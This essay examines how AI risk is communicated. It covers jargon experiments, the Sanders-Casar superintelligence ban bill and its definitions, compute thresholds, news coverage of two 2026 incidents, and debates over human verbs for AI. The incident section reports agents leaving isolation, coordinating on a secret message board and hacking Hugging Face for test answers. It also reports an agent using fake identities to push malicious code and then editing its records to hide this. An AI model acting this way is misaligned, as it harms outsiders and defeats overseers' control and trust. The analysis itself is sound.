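Psychologists have tested the advice to avoid jargon, mostly on other subjects. Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019), in *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, had 650 Americans read three short paragraphs, on self-driving cars, surgical robots and the printing of living tissue. About half read versions with ten technical terms in each paragraph, and the rest read versions with simpler words. Half of the participants could also see definitions by moving the mouse over underlined terms.

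People rated how easily they could take in the text on a seven-point scale. The jargon group averaged 4.57 and the others 5.27. Definitions made no detectable difference. People who found the reading harder were more inclined to argue with it, and those who argued with it saw the technologies as riskier and supported them less. The resulting effects were small, about a tenth of a point on perceived risk and slightly less on support. Bullock and colleagues also measured these reactions too close together to be sure which caused which.

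The same participants answered questions about themselves. Those who had read jargon were less interested in science and felt less qualified to discuss it, again whether or not they could see definitions, according to Ohio State University's *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics* (2020). Hillary Shulman, who led this part of the research, thinks difficult words make readers feel they do not belong. The resulting article, *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement*, attributes the lower interest to a weaker sense of belonging to the science community.

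One of the sentences is about AI. In the difficult version, a surgical robot works "because of AI integration through motion scaling and tremor reduction". In the easy version, it works because of "programming" that makes its movements more precise and less shaky. The easy version is much better English, but it replaces AI with programming. A reader might well conclude that someone wrote rules for every movement, which is the first idea people need to unlearn about systems that developers train.

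Easy texts may also make people overconfident. Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy* (2016) describes an experiment in which 73 Germans without scientific training read two popular articles about health and two written for experts. After reading the popular articles, they trusted their own judgement more and were less keen to consult an expert. They seem to have taken their understanding of the articles as a sign that they understood the subject.

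Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021), in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, tested whether this also happens when people already have an opinion. They chose 43 students who strongly believed that humans cause climate change. Each read four texts, two that supported this belief and two that attributed climate change to natural causes. One text of each kind was full of technical terms, and the other used familiar words. The table gives the students' average ratings after reading, on a scale from 1 to 7.

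| | Agrees with belief, easy | Agrees with belief, difficult | Contradicts belief, easy | Contradicts belief, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the claim | 5.63 | 4.79 | 3.16 | 2.95 |
| Trust in own judgement | 4.56 | 3.51 | 3.35 | 3.05 |
| Wish to rely on an expert | 3.88 | 4.86 | 4.67 | 4.40 |

Easy wording had a clear effect only when students already agreed with the text. If the same is true of AI, a simple pitch about extinction will make worried people more certain but do little to persuade the rest. A simple dismissal would likewise mainly reassure people who already think the danger is hype. Scharrer and colleagues also note that earlier warnings about a topic's complexity weakened the effect of easy texts but didn't remove it.

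The effect may be less general than these small studies suggest. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* lists about a decade of experiments that found it in one form or another. But in *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks (2025) gave 1,192 people a text with varying amounts of jargon and found that readers of the plainer versions did not become overconfident. Those readers also thought the author more honest and better-intentioned. Speakers therefore have good reason to use plain words, and the evidence that doing so makes listeners overconfident is mixed.

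Jargon can create a false sense of understanding. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine experiments with 6,698 people. Some read circular explanations, such as one saying that crushed candy gives off light because crushing it can produce light. Adding a phrase about colliding "charged leptons" made people more satisfied with the explanation, although it was no easier to understand. Even made-up words had this effect. People seemed to assume that the unfamiliar words supplied what the explanation was missing. Adding jargon to a complete explanation did not make it more satisfying.

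The explanation "It would seek power because of instrumental convergence" is nearly circular for someone who does not know the term, so it may satisfy an audience without teaching them anything. Cruz and Lombrozo found that people became less impressed by such explanations after trying to answer a follow-up question or explain the matter themselves. A speaker could therefore ask listeners to say in their own words why a system might resist being switched off.

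### Tests with messages about AI

Experiments with AI texts have mostly measured concern. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *AI Risk Communication for Public Mobilization*, risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. In Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), focus groups rated messages moment by moment. Conservative and liberal men and women all responded well to a story that began with present problems such as jobs and privacy, moved on to a recent incident and then came to catastrophe.

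That order may win support for safety rules, but it could leave people thinking that superintelligence is a larger version of job losses and privacy problems. Yudkowsky and Soares think that it is a different kind of danger and that solving the present problems would not remove it.

Written arguments have produced less clear results. For *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, AI Impacts ran a small survey, found the answers very confusing, and repeated it, for four rounds in total. One reader of the post was struck that adding counterarguments reversed the direction of the effect. If that result is reliable, the opinion an audience forms after one short pitch may last only until they hear a counterargument.

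The closest thing to a test of the book itself is a survey reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). It covered the audience at a talk Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026. He spoke for about 13 minutes, spent 35 in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised objections, and took questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys both before and after. They estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies continued largely unimpeded, and their average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

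People who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates most. Of these 15, nine gave a higher estimate afterwards and none a lower one, and their average rose by 12 points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, eight kept the same estimate and two lowered theirs, which is too few to show a trend. The survey had no comparison group, Soares was both the speaker and one of the two researchers, and people who choose to attend a talk with that title are not typical. Some may also have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, although the survey was anonymous.

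The newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign of greater clarity. But an hour of clear explanation may also have made a hard question feel easier than it is, as the popular health articles seem to have done. In a 2023 survey with a similar question, AI researchers gave a median of 5 percent and an average of 16, because a minority gave much higher numbers. Their answers may have changed, since AI has advanced a great deal, but learning that experts disagree this much would have given people little reason to become more confident.

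## A bill that has to define superintelligence

Unlike a speaker warning an audience about superintelligence, a law that bans it has to settle exactly which systems the word covers, because people could go to prison for building them.

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, but its wording matters even if it fails. Lawmakers in Britain also want a ban (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent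 AI*), and they will have the same difficulty defining superintelligence.

### What the bill would ban

The sponsors published a summary of the bill, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, when they announced it in early September. A system would count as superintelligence if it passed either of two tests. The first covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

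The first test seems to have become narrower by the time the bill was introduced. A system now has to beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Under the earlier wording, it only had to match human performance across a "broad range" of tasks, which could be well under half of them.

The bill also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which means any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in a libertarian magazine. That article and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them describe these abilities:

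- automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers
- helping substantially with the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving people
- modifying its own functions

Sanders's office also mentioned the ability to subvert shutdown commands, according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*. Under the bill, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of these characteristics, even for use inside a company.

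The sponsors described their aim more simply in a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, using the phrase "machines humans cannot control". But the bill's first test measures ability and does not mention control. It would ban a system that outperformed people at most things even if the system always obeyed them, which a voter who knew only the slogan would not expect.

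### Three systems under the definition

The chess program Stockfish would clearly stay legal. However well it plays, it works in only one domain and can't plan anything away from the board. It fails both tests and has none of the listed characteristics.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which can complete software tasks that take a person about a working week, is much harder to classify. To apply the first test, a regulator needs a list of domains, a human standard to compare the model with, and a rule for what counts as "most". The definition that Stan reports provides only the rule, which a regulator can't apply without the list.

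Suppose the regulator lists ten kinds of mental work, and the model beats an average adult at eight of them. It beats the best specialists at three and matches them at another three.

| Wording | Compared with an average adult | Compared with the best specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds people across a broad range | At least 8 of 10, so banned | 6 of 10, so probably banned |
| Beats people in most domains | 8 of 10, so banned | 3 of 10, so legal |

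The same model is therefore legal or illegal depending on which humans the regulator compares it with. MIRI defines superintelligence as substantially surpassing humans in all capacities, so its definition would not cover this model on either comparison.

The list of domains matters just as much, because AI performance is uneven across tasks and the count therefore depends on how the work is divided. AI would do better on a list that treated every branch of mathematics as a separate domain than on one that did the same for every kind of office job. This would hardly matter for a crane, since a crane that can lift ten tonnes of steel can usually lift ten tonnes of bricks.

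The second test can't be run directly, because a regulator can't let a system try to disempower humanity to find out whether it is able to. The regulator would have to test smaller abilities, such as hacking, and infer the rest. A model that recognised the tests might also hold back.

The third case is the models that Anthropic uses in its own research. Whether or not they pass either test, they may have the first precursor characteristic. METR thinks AI's help with research explains most of the recent doubling in the company's pace. If that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, Anthropic could not legally keep these models. Other developers might have the same problem. In September, *AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) reported disclosures from the industry's leading laboratories that AI was increasingly building the next version of itself.

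### An objection from the sponsors' own press release

Reason mainly objects that the bill would outlaw the best AI already in use. Its best evidence is the sponsors' September press release, in which they said today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list. Reason accepts that people could argue over "greatly accelerate", but points out that the bill also covers systems that "automate" research, without qualification.

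This objection is strong but not quite conclusive. The bill refers to automating "the process" of AI research and development, which could mean all of it or any part of it. OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, so they automate parts of the process but clearly not the whole. A court might accept the narrower reading, under which the bill covers only systems that automate the whole process. But a company would have to guess which reading the court would choose, and Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, and an engineer who had read the press release would find it hard to claim they were unaware of the risk.

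Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. That is compatible with Reason's interpretation, under which many smaller systems would remain legal. But if Reason is right, the bill would affect the models behind the leading chatbots, while most people who hear that a bill bans superintelligence will probably expect it to affect some future machine.

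In November, Casar proposed something narrower. The day after METR published its estimate for Anthropic, he posted "Ban RSI". RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. In an interview released on 11 November, eight days before Reason's article, he called for a "skinny bill" covering only RSI and thought some Republicans might support it.

A skinny bill would not have to settle what counts as most human tasks, but it would have to define recursive self-improvement. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the original bill, which, according to Reason, uses the term once and never defines it. An AI assistant that fixes a bug in training software improves AI very slightly, while Casar clearly has in mind a system that designs, trains and tests its successor without help. The leading companies are somewhere between the two.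 Lawmakers could draw the line at a certain pace of progress, as Anthropic does in its safety policy, but that line has proved hard to apply.

### Counting operations instead

Gizmodo compares Sanders's treatment of superintelligence to that of enriched uranium. Uranium is much easier to regulate, because a laboratory can measure what percentage of it is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and regulators call it "highly enriched" at 20 percent or more. AI's closest equivalent is the number of calculations used to train a model.

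Sanders and Casar use this number for their temporary pause, which Stan reports would apply to systems trained with at least $10^{25}$ operations, or ten trillion trillion. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the same threshold poses "systemic risk" and gives its developer extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on AI safety and transparency, sets its threshold at $10^{26}$ operations.

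An operation is one addition or multiplication. For an ordinary language model, a good approximation of the total is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D,$$

where $N$ is how many adjustable numbers the model has and $D$ is how many tokens it trains on. For each token, the model uses each number in about one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the numbers takes about twice as many operations again, which makes six.

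| Model | Adjustable numbers | Training tokens | Operations | Above $10^{25}$? | Above $10^{26}$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | $3.2 \times 10^{23}$ | No | No |
| Largest Llama 3.1 (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ | Yes | No |

A developer can do this calculation before training starts, and an inspector can check it roughly against the hardware. Neither has to decide what intelligence is or which humans to compare the model with. If 10,000 chips each carry out $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, they reach $10^{25}$ operations in about 29 days and $10^{26}$ in about 290.

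Although these thresholds are clear, a lay reader learns nothing from them about how a model behaves. A developer could use the same number of operations to train one model that refuses to help with weapons and another that readily helps. A system trained with few operations can also be harmful. A paper from the California State Assembly describes automated decision systems, relatively simple programs that use predictions to guide decisions in fields such as employment and criminal justice. These systems can discriminate or wrongly deny people opportunities, and they would normally fall far below either threshold.

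So the count works best for choosing which models to examine. Europe and California use it roughly like that, to decide which developers have to test and report, while the Sanders and Casar bill would use it to decide which projects have to stop.

A fixed number also ages, because developers find ways to get the same ability from less computing. Suppose that the operations needed for a given level of ability halve every year. A model that needs $10^{26}$ today would then need only $10^{25}$ after

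$$\log_2 10 \approx 3.3 \text{ years}.$$

Someone could then build an equally capable model using far less computing than California's threshold. As computing gets cheaper, more unremarkable models will cross that threshold. The count also leaves out the computing a model does after training, such as when it writes out intermediate steps before answering.

Lawmakers can plan for this by letting officials revise the number. In September 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which also uses $10^{26}$. According to a summary on Congress Docket, the Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition of advanced AI for Congress to approve. But to choose a new number sensibly, officials would have to know which abilities they were worried about. The bill also defines superintelligence in words, mentioning long-term autonomous operation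 and superhuman cognitive performance. Applying that definition would require a list of tasks and a human standard too.

### "Super intelligence" at the United Nations

The day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it "sound fake". According to Roll Call, he also said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was well ahead of China.

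The word "superintelligence" usually refers to AI that does not exist yet. Trump used it for AI in general, including systems that millions of people already use. Someone who heard both men that week could reasonably have concluded that Sanders wanted to jail people for making chatbots, or that superintelligence had already arrived and was nothing to worry about. A court would apply the bill's definition whatever the president called AI, but voters and members of Congress first have to decide whether they want such a law.

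Kyrylenko (2026), in *From AI to "Super Intelligence"*, an article in the conservative magazine The New American, reported in October that the White House and major technology companies were replacing "AI" with "super intelligence". If the report is right, a survey question about banning superintelligence will become harder to interpret, because some people will be answering about a future machine and others about ChatGPT.

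Amber Sinha, a contributing editor at Tech Policy Press, thinks the trouble began long before Trump's speech. *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (Sinha, 2026) traces it to 1955, when the computer scientist John McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" for a workshop that needed funding, largely to distinguish it from the rival field of cybernetics. The name encouraged people to compare computers with human minds. McCarthy's colleague Marvin Minsky later called "intelligence" a "suitcase word" because people pack many different things into it, such as reasoning, perception and planning.

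Minsky's suitcase helps explain why the bill's first test is so hard to apply. A system can be far ahead of people in one of these abilities and behind them in another, and adding "super" to "intelligence" doesn't settle which abilities count. Sinha suggests treating AI as what the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein called a family resemblance, a group of things that share overlapping features but no single essential one. The legal scholar Daniel Solove has treated privacy in this way. The bill's list of precursor characteristics looks like a step in that direction, except that a single characteristic is enough for a ban. A law closer to Sinha's idea might require several at once. That would make accidental bans less likely, but it would also make the law more likely to miss a dangerous system with only one of the characteristics.

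Sinha also objects to calling a chatbot's false statements "hallucinations", because the word implies that the system normally perceives the truth. Sinha instead describes a language model as a text-prediction engine that does exactly the same thing whether its answer is true or false. This description is a useful warning against trusting a confident tone, but it is too simple. Claude, for example, has internal features for familiar names that affect whether it answers or declines. A legislator who took Sinha's description literally would think developers could not make a model decline more often when it lacks the answer, and might leave such a requirement out of the law.

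## Reports that an AI "went rogue", and experiments on human words for machines

Most people who learn of a misbehaving AI agent, including legislators, learn of it from the news. In the summer of 2026, news reports usually said that the AI had "gone rogue". People normally say this of a person or an animal, such as a spy who stops taking orders. Applied to an AI, it suggests that the system dropped its task and began to pursue its own aims. The organisations involved in two incidents that July published detailed accounts, so we can compare the phrase with what happened.

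### A break-in to find the answers

In mid-July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack log contained more than 17,000 events. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attacker was a group of its own models.

The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden text. To measure the most they could do, OpenAI had made them less inclined to refuse hacking tasks and had left off the filters that normally block such work. It had also tried to isolate them from the internet. The models found a way to get online, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

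OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a fuller account in August. In May, during training, agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving one another notes on an internal server. In early July the server failed, and OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the notes. The people in charge of the repair did not know about the message board, and the tests resumed. Within days the agents had a new message board and were dividing up the work.

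The test itself helps explain why the agents persisted. Of its 898 tasks, 198 (22 percent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most of these agents had already obtained the hidden text by cheating, but they had read online that the test also checked how an agent found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so days of further hacking did not raise their scores.

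The day after OpenAI's announcement, Fortune (2026) wrote that the models had "escaped" and carried out a "multistep plot of its own creation". In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, an analysis for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Sherman (2026) wrote that two models "had gone rogue". Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but a reader who knows only the short version would not guess that OpenAI had told them to hack something, or that it had removed the usual safeguards first.

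The short version also leaves out OpenAI's share of the responsibility, some of which became public only in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that a June alert did not stop the test and that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Because the agents had been rewarded for similar behaviour, their training was probably part of the cause, though "rogue" suggests that they broke with it.

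A week after its first article, Fortune (2026) instead told readers that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was only completing a task. A Hugging Face employee who had helped to analyse the attack said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The employee may well be right, but Fortune's claim looks wrong given the written reasoning that OpenAI later released. One agent described its actions as an "arguably unauthorized" attack on a third party, then noted that it still needed the solution. Written reasoning is an imperfect record of why a model acts, but it would have been a mistake to expect the agents to stop once they recognised that the target was off limits.

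### Fake identities and a real maintainer

On 28 July, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving one of its tests. In that test, AI agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the company's model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the task in nine of its 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

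In the worst run, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used several fake identities to pressure the maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no sign of harm outside the test.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the institute contributed to the incident. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that the task had no legitimate solution.

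These conditions do not explain everything, because some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. The models also differed. Mythos 5 went beyond the task in about 21 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. The lower figures do not prove better behaviour, since a weaker model might stay within the rules only because it can't think of a way around them. But a listener who is told only about AISI's settings would expect much the same from every model.

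News reports included different amounts of this detail. The subheading of *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) says the models "went rogue". The Record wrote that the agent had done all this "without human instruction", which is true of the deception but not of the hacking. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported the internet access and the missing filters, and that AISI did not know to what extent the agent thought the situation was fictional.

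Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* has a dramatic headline, but the article supplies nearly all the missing facts. It quotes Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who objected that people were lumping different failures together. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of an isolated environment, Anthropic and Meta had connected earlier tests to the internet by accident, and AISI had connected its test on purpose. Martin said nobody was monitoring the tests in any of these cases. People who hear "rogue" several times in one summer might think the same thing keeps happening.

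In October AISI published a study of why Mythos 5 had behaved this way, which Tech Times UK covered in *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026). The model received warnings only after the July attack, in simulated replays with no real victims. But the headline adds that the AI continued "even when tests flagged the risk to real people", which reads as if the model had been warned during the attack itself. AISI (2026) found that telling the model its target was a real, uninvolved person did not make it attack less often.

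"No mercy" is also a poor description of the findings. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. These findings are more useful to a user than the headline because they show that a model's answer to a question about right and wrong may be a bad guide to what it will do during a task.

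The table compares four short versions with what the published accounts show.

| Short version | What a listener would expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| It went rogue | The system abandons its task | Most of the activity still served the task |
| It acted without human instruction | Nobody asked it to hack anything | Both tests asked for hacking |
| It didn't know what it was doing | A clear warning would stop it | Warnings did not lower Mythos 5's attack rate in the replays |
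| It only did what people asked | A fair, solvable task would prevent the problem | Some agents overstepped on solvable tasks too |

### The case against human verbs

The last row of the table is close to the view of Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Mitchell thinks the word "rogue" hides the human decisions behind an incident. Several writers want to go further and stop using human verbs for AI altogether.

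Anika Collier Navaroli writes an advice column on technology for journalists. Her October 2026 piece in Columbia Journalism Review, *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*, begins with a young relative who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi by working out that the password was a last name and a room number, which nobody would describe as escaping containment. Navaroli also quotes the Associated Press, which warns journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand" and advises them to explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect.

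That is excellent advice for reporting either incident, because following it would have supplied most of the missing facts. The story about the child is less convincing. Navaroli attributes the child's success to pattern recognition and "a ton of motivation", but the Associated Press says AI lacks motivation. The column also refers to "OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face". This puts the responsibility on a company, as critics of using human verbs for AI recommend, but a newcomer could take it to mean that OpenAI's staff decided to attack another firm.

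In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), Emily Bender, who co-wrote the "stochastic parrot" paper, and the computer scientist Nanna Inie argue against describing AI systems in human terms. They object to saying that a system "told" someone something or "lied", because both verbs imply an intention to communicate. They think such words encourage misplaced trust and draw attention away from the people who build and use the systems. The privacy group EPIC makes a similar complaint about headlines such as "AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself".

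In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (June 2026), Bender and Inie suggested replacements for wording that describes AI systems as if they were people. "ChatGPT assisted students" becomes "the students used ChatGPT", and a system's "goal" becomes its "success condition". They admit that some of their phrases are clunky, but consider this partly an advantage because it makes people stop and think.

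The first replacement loses nothing, and it makes clear who did the homework. The same replacement is harder to apply to an agent. "AISI used Mythos 5 to submit malicious code to a stranger's project" wrongly suggests that AISI wanted this. The second replacement fails in the OpenAI case. The agents already had the hidden text, which was all that the real success condition required, but they carried on because they were working towards a different condition that existed only in what they had read about the test.

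Replacing "lied" with "output false text" also loses information, because the new phrase covers both a chatbot that gets a date wrong and an agent that invents people to win a stranger's approval. The chatbot will probably correct the date if someone points out the error, while the agent changed its records. Anthropic called the agent's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", although the company has an interest in how people see its product.

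Mild language also carries a risk. If a journalist describes the Hugging Face break-in as a fault in some testing software, readers will not expect another attack like it. The break-in was the first publicly known case of AI agents designing and carrying out such an attack on their own, and Platformer's column *A big week for AI denialism* complains that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied.

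### Three ways to predict a machine

The usual defence of human verbs is that they help people predict. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of doing this, and called them stances. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, based an experiment on them. A chess computer makes a good example:

- From the **physical stance**, someone predicts what the machine will do from its parts and the laws of physics. If the battery is empty, it will not move at all.
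- From the **design stance**, they assume that it works as its makers intended. If they press the "new game" button, a new game will start.
- From the **intentional stance**, they treat it as an agent with beliefs and goals, and expect it to do whatever serves those goals. If they leave their queen undefended, it will take the queen.

Even a person who knows nothing about the program can easily make the third prediction. Someone using the physical stance could in principle reach the same answer, but only by tracing millions of electrical events. Using the intentional stance doesn't require believing that the computer enjoys winning, because the stance is justified by its correct predictions.

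Predicting a language model's behavior from its physical makeup (the physical stance) is unworkable, because calculating what its billions of numbers will produce amounts to running the model. Predicting behavior from what a system was designed to do (the design stance) works better for a pocket calculator than for a trained system, whose makers did not choose its parts one by one. The design stance led to the wrong prediction in July, when OpenAI's agents did not stay isolated and work separately as the company had intended.

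The intentional stance explains the agents' behavior better. If an agent has the goal of passing the test and believes that passing depends on how it found the hidden text, it will keep looking for a proper solution after it has the text, as many agents did. This is a strong case for Dennett's approach because the belief was false. The extra days of hacking are easy to explain by what the agents believed about the test, but not by how the test really worked.

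Some intention words are more useful than others for predicting what a system will do, though. "It went rogue" wrongly suggests that the agents wanted freedom, so a reader would expect them to ignore the test once they were out. The better description is that they wanted to pass, which would lead a reader to expect them to look for answers. Even this is incomplete, because OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access for the group, which one agent called a "swarm".

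Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies deception by AI systems, told Scientific American that in both incidents agents chose routes that looked useful but that their operators had not authorised. This is an intentional description, but it mentions no feelings or rebellion, and a listener can apply it to new cases. For example, an agent that has to book a cheap flight might use a discount meant for someone else.

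### Two meanings of "learning"

Critics also object that many of the field's technical terms are ordinary words, and that people confuse the two meanings. In machine learning, "learning" means adjusting a model's numbers so that it scores better. In everyday speech, people who have learned something usually understand it and can often say where they learned it. Confusing these meanings leads people to argue that the system learns, that whatever learns comes to understand, and that the system therefore understands. This argument fails because it uses the technical meaning of "learns" in the first step and the everyday meaning in the second.

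The computer scientist Drew McDermott made this complaint in 1976, in a passage that Bender and Inie quote. He argued that a programmer who names the main part of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to show. He called such names "wishful mnemonics" and suggested naming the part G0034 instead, then seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it understood something.

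The everyday meaning leads users to make wrong predictions. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, a chatbot has no access to its training data after training, so Google's Gemini is no better a source on whether it was trained on a certain book than on whether a competitor's chatbot was. Users may expect a reliable answer anyway, because a person who has studied a book can usually say so. In the same article, the ethicist Joanna Bryson says that human metaphors are normal and harmless for cars and ships, but cause mistakes when the thing is close to being human.

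McDermott's remedy suits programmers better than the public. A label like G0034 misleads nobody, but it doesn't help a lay listener predict anything either. Physicists use the everyday word "work" in a technical sense, in which someone who stands still holding a heavy box does no work. They kept the word and teach students the difference. A journalist could likewise write that a model "learned" from books and add that it contains no record of which ones.

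Dennett's defenders and the critics could agree about all of this and still disagree about how readers will understand such language. Researchers can test whether readers take "it wanted to pass the test" as shorthand, as the defenders think they can, or come away believing that the machine has desires, as the critics think they will.

### Beasts, viruses and Dr. AI

The best-known experiments on metaphor described crime as a beast or a virus. The psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky published five of them in 2011. People read a short report about rising crime in an invented city and suggested what to do. In one experiment, 71 percent of those who read "beast" suggested stronger law enforcement, compared with 54 percent of those who read "virus". Hardly anyone gave the metaphor as a reason for their suggestion, and most pointed to the crime statistics, which were the same in both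 versions. The metaphor had no effect when it came at the end of the report, so it seems to have worked by shaping how people read the rest.

Gerard Steen and colleagues could not reproduce the result in four experiments reported in 2014. They added a version without any metaphor, and in two of the experiments they also asked about people's preferences before the reading. People favoured enforcement more after reading any version, and the choice of metaphor made no difference. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion on crime had shifted since their first study, and they found an effect again with updated materials. If one word can change people's minds about crime, it apparently does so only under fairly narrow conditions.

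An experiment by Dawson Petersen and Amit Almor (2025) bears more directly on the argument about "rogue" AI. Participants read a story in which a system called Dr. AI gave dangerous health advice. One version described Dr. AI as an agent and the other as an instrument. Readers with little experience of AI held the system more responsible when the story presented it as an agent, but readers with more experience did not. This supports Bender and Inie's worry about blame, at least for readers with little experience of AI, who also depend most on news reports.

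### Videos about machines, tools and companions

Chen and colleagues tested whole messages instead of single verbs. In November 2024 they assigned 470 Americans without special knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos or none. Each video lasted less than five minutes and had the same narrator, introduction and explanation of how language models learn from data. The videos differed in one section, which presented language models as machines that work by a certain mechanism, as tools for certain tasks, or as possible companions with intentions. These three portrayals followed Dennett's three stances.

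Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities. The researchers sorted the capacities into three groups by how people's answers clustered. The group they called emotional includes having intentions, holding beliefs and being self-aware.

| Average rating | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacities, such as remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
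| Emotional capacities, such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| How human-like language models are | 2.62 | 2.15 |

The companion video raised the first two ratings by about half a point each. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities that the video had mentioned, so viewers had drawn conclusions beyond what it said. But 2.15 is still near the bottom of the scale, so most viewers evidently did not come to believe that the machine had feelings. The machine and tool videos described a language model in mechanical terms for a few minutes, but they did not lower these ratings below those of people who had watched no video.

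Contrary to what the critics would expect, people who had watched the companion video trusted the output of language models less than those who had watched the tool video (4.31 compared with 4.77). Calling something a tool may suggest that it works reliably, as a hammer does. Watching any of the videos also made people more confident in their ratings, which resembles the overconfidence seen in some experiments on easy science texts.

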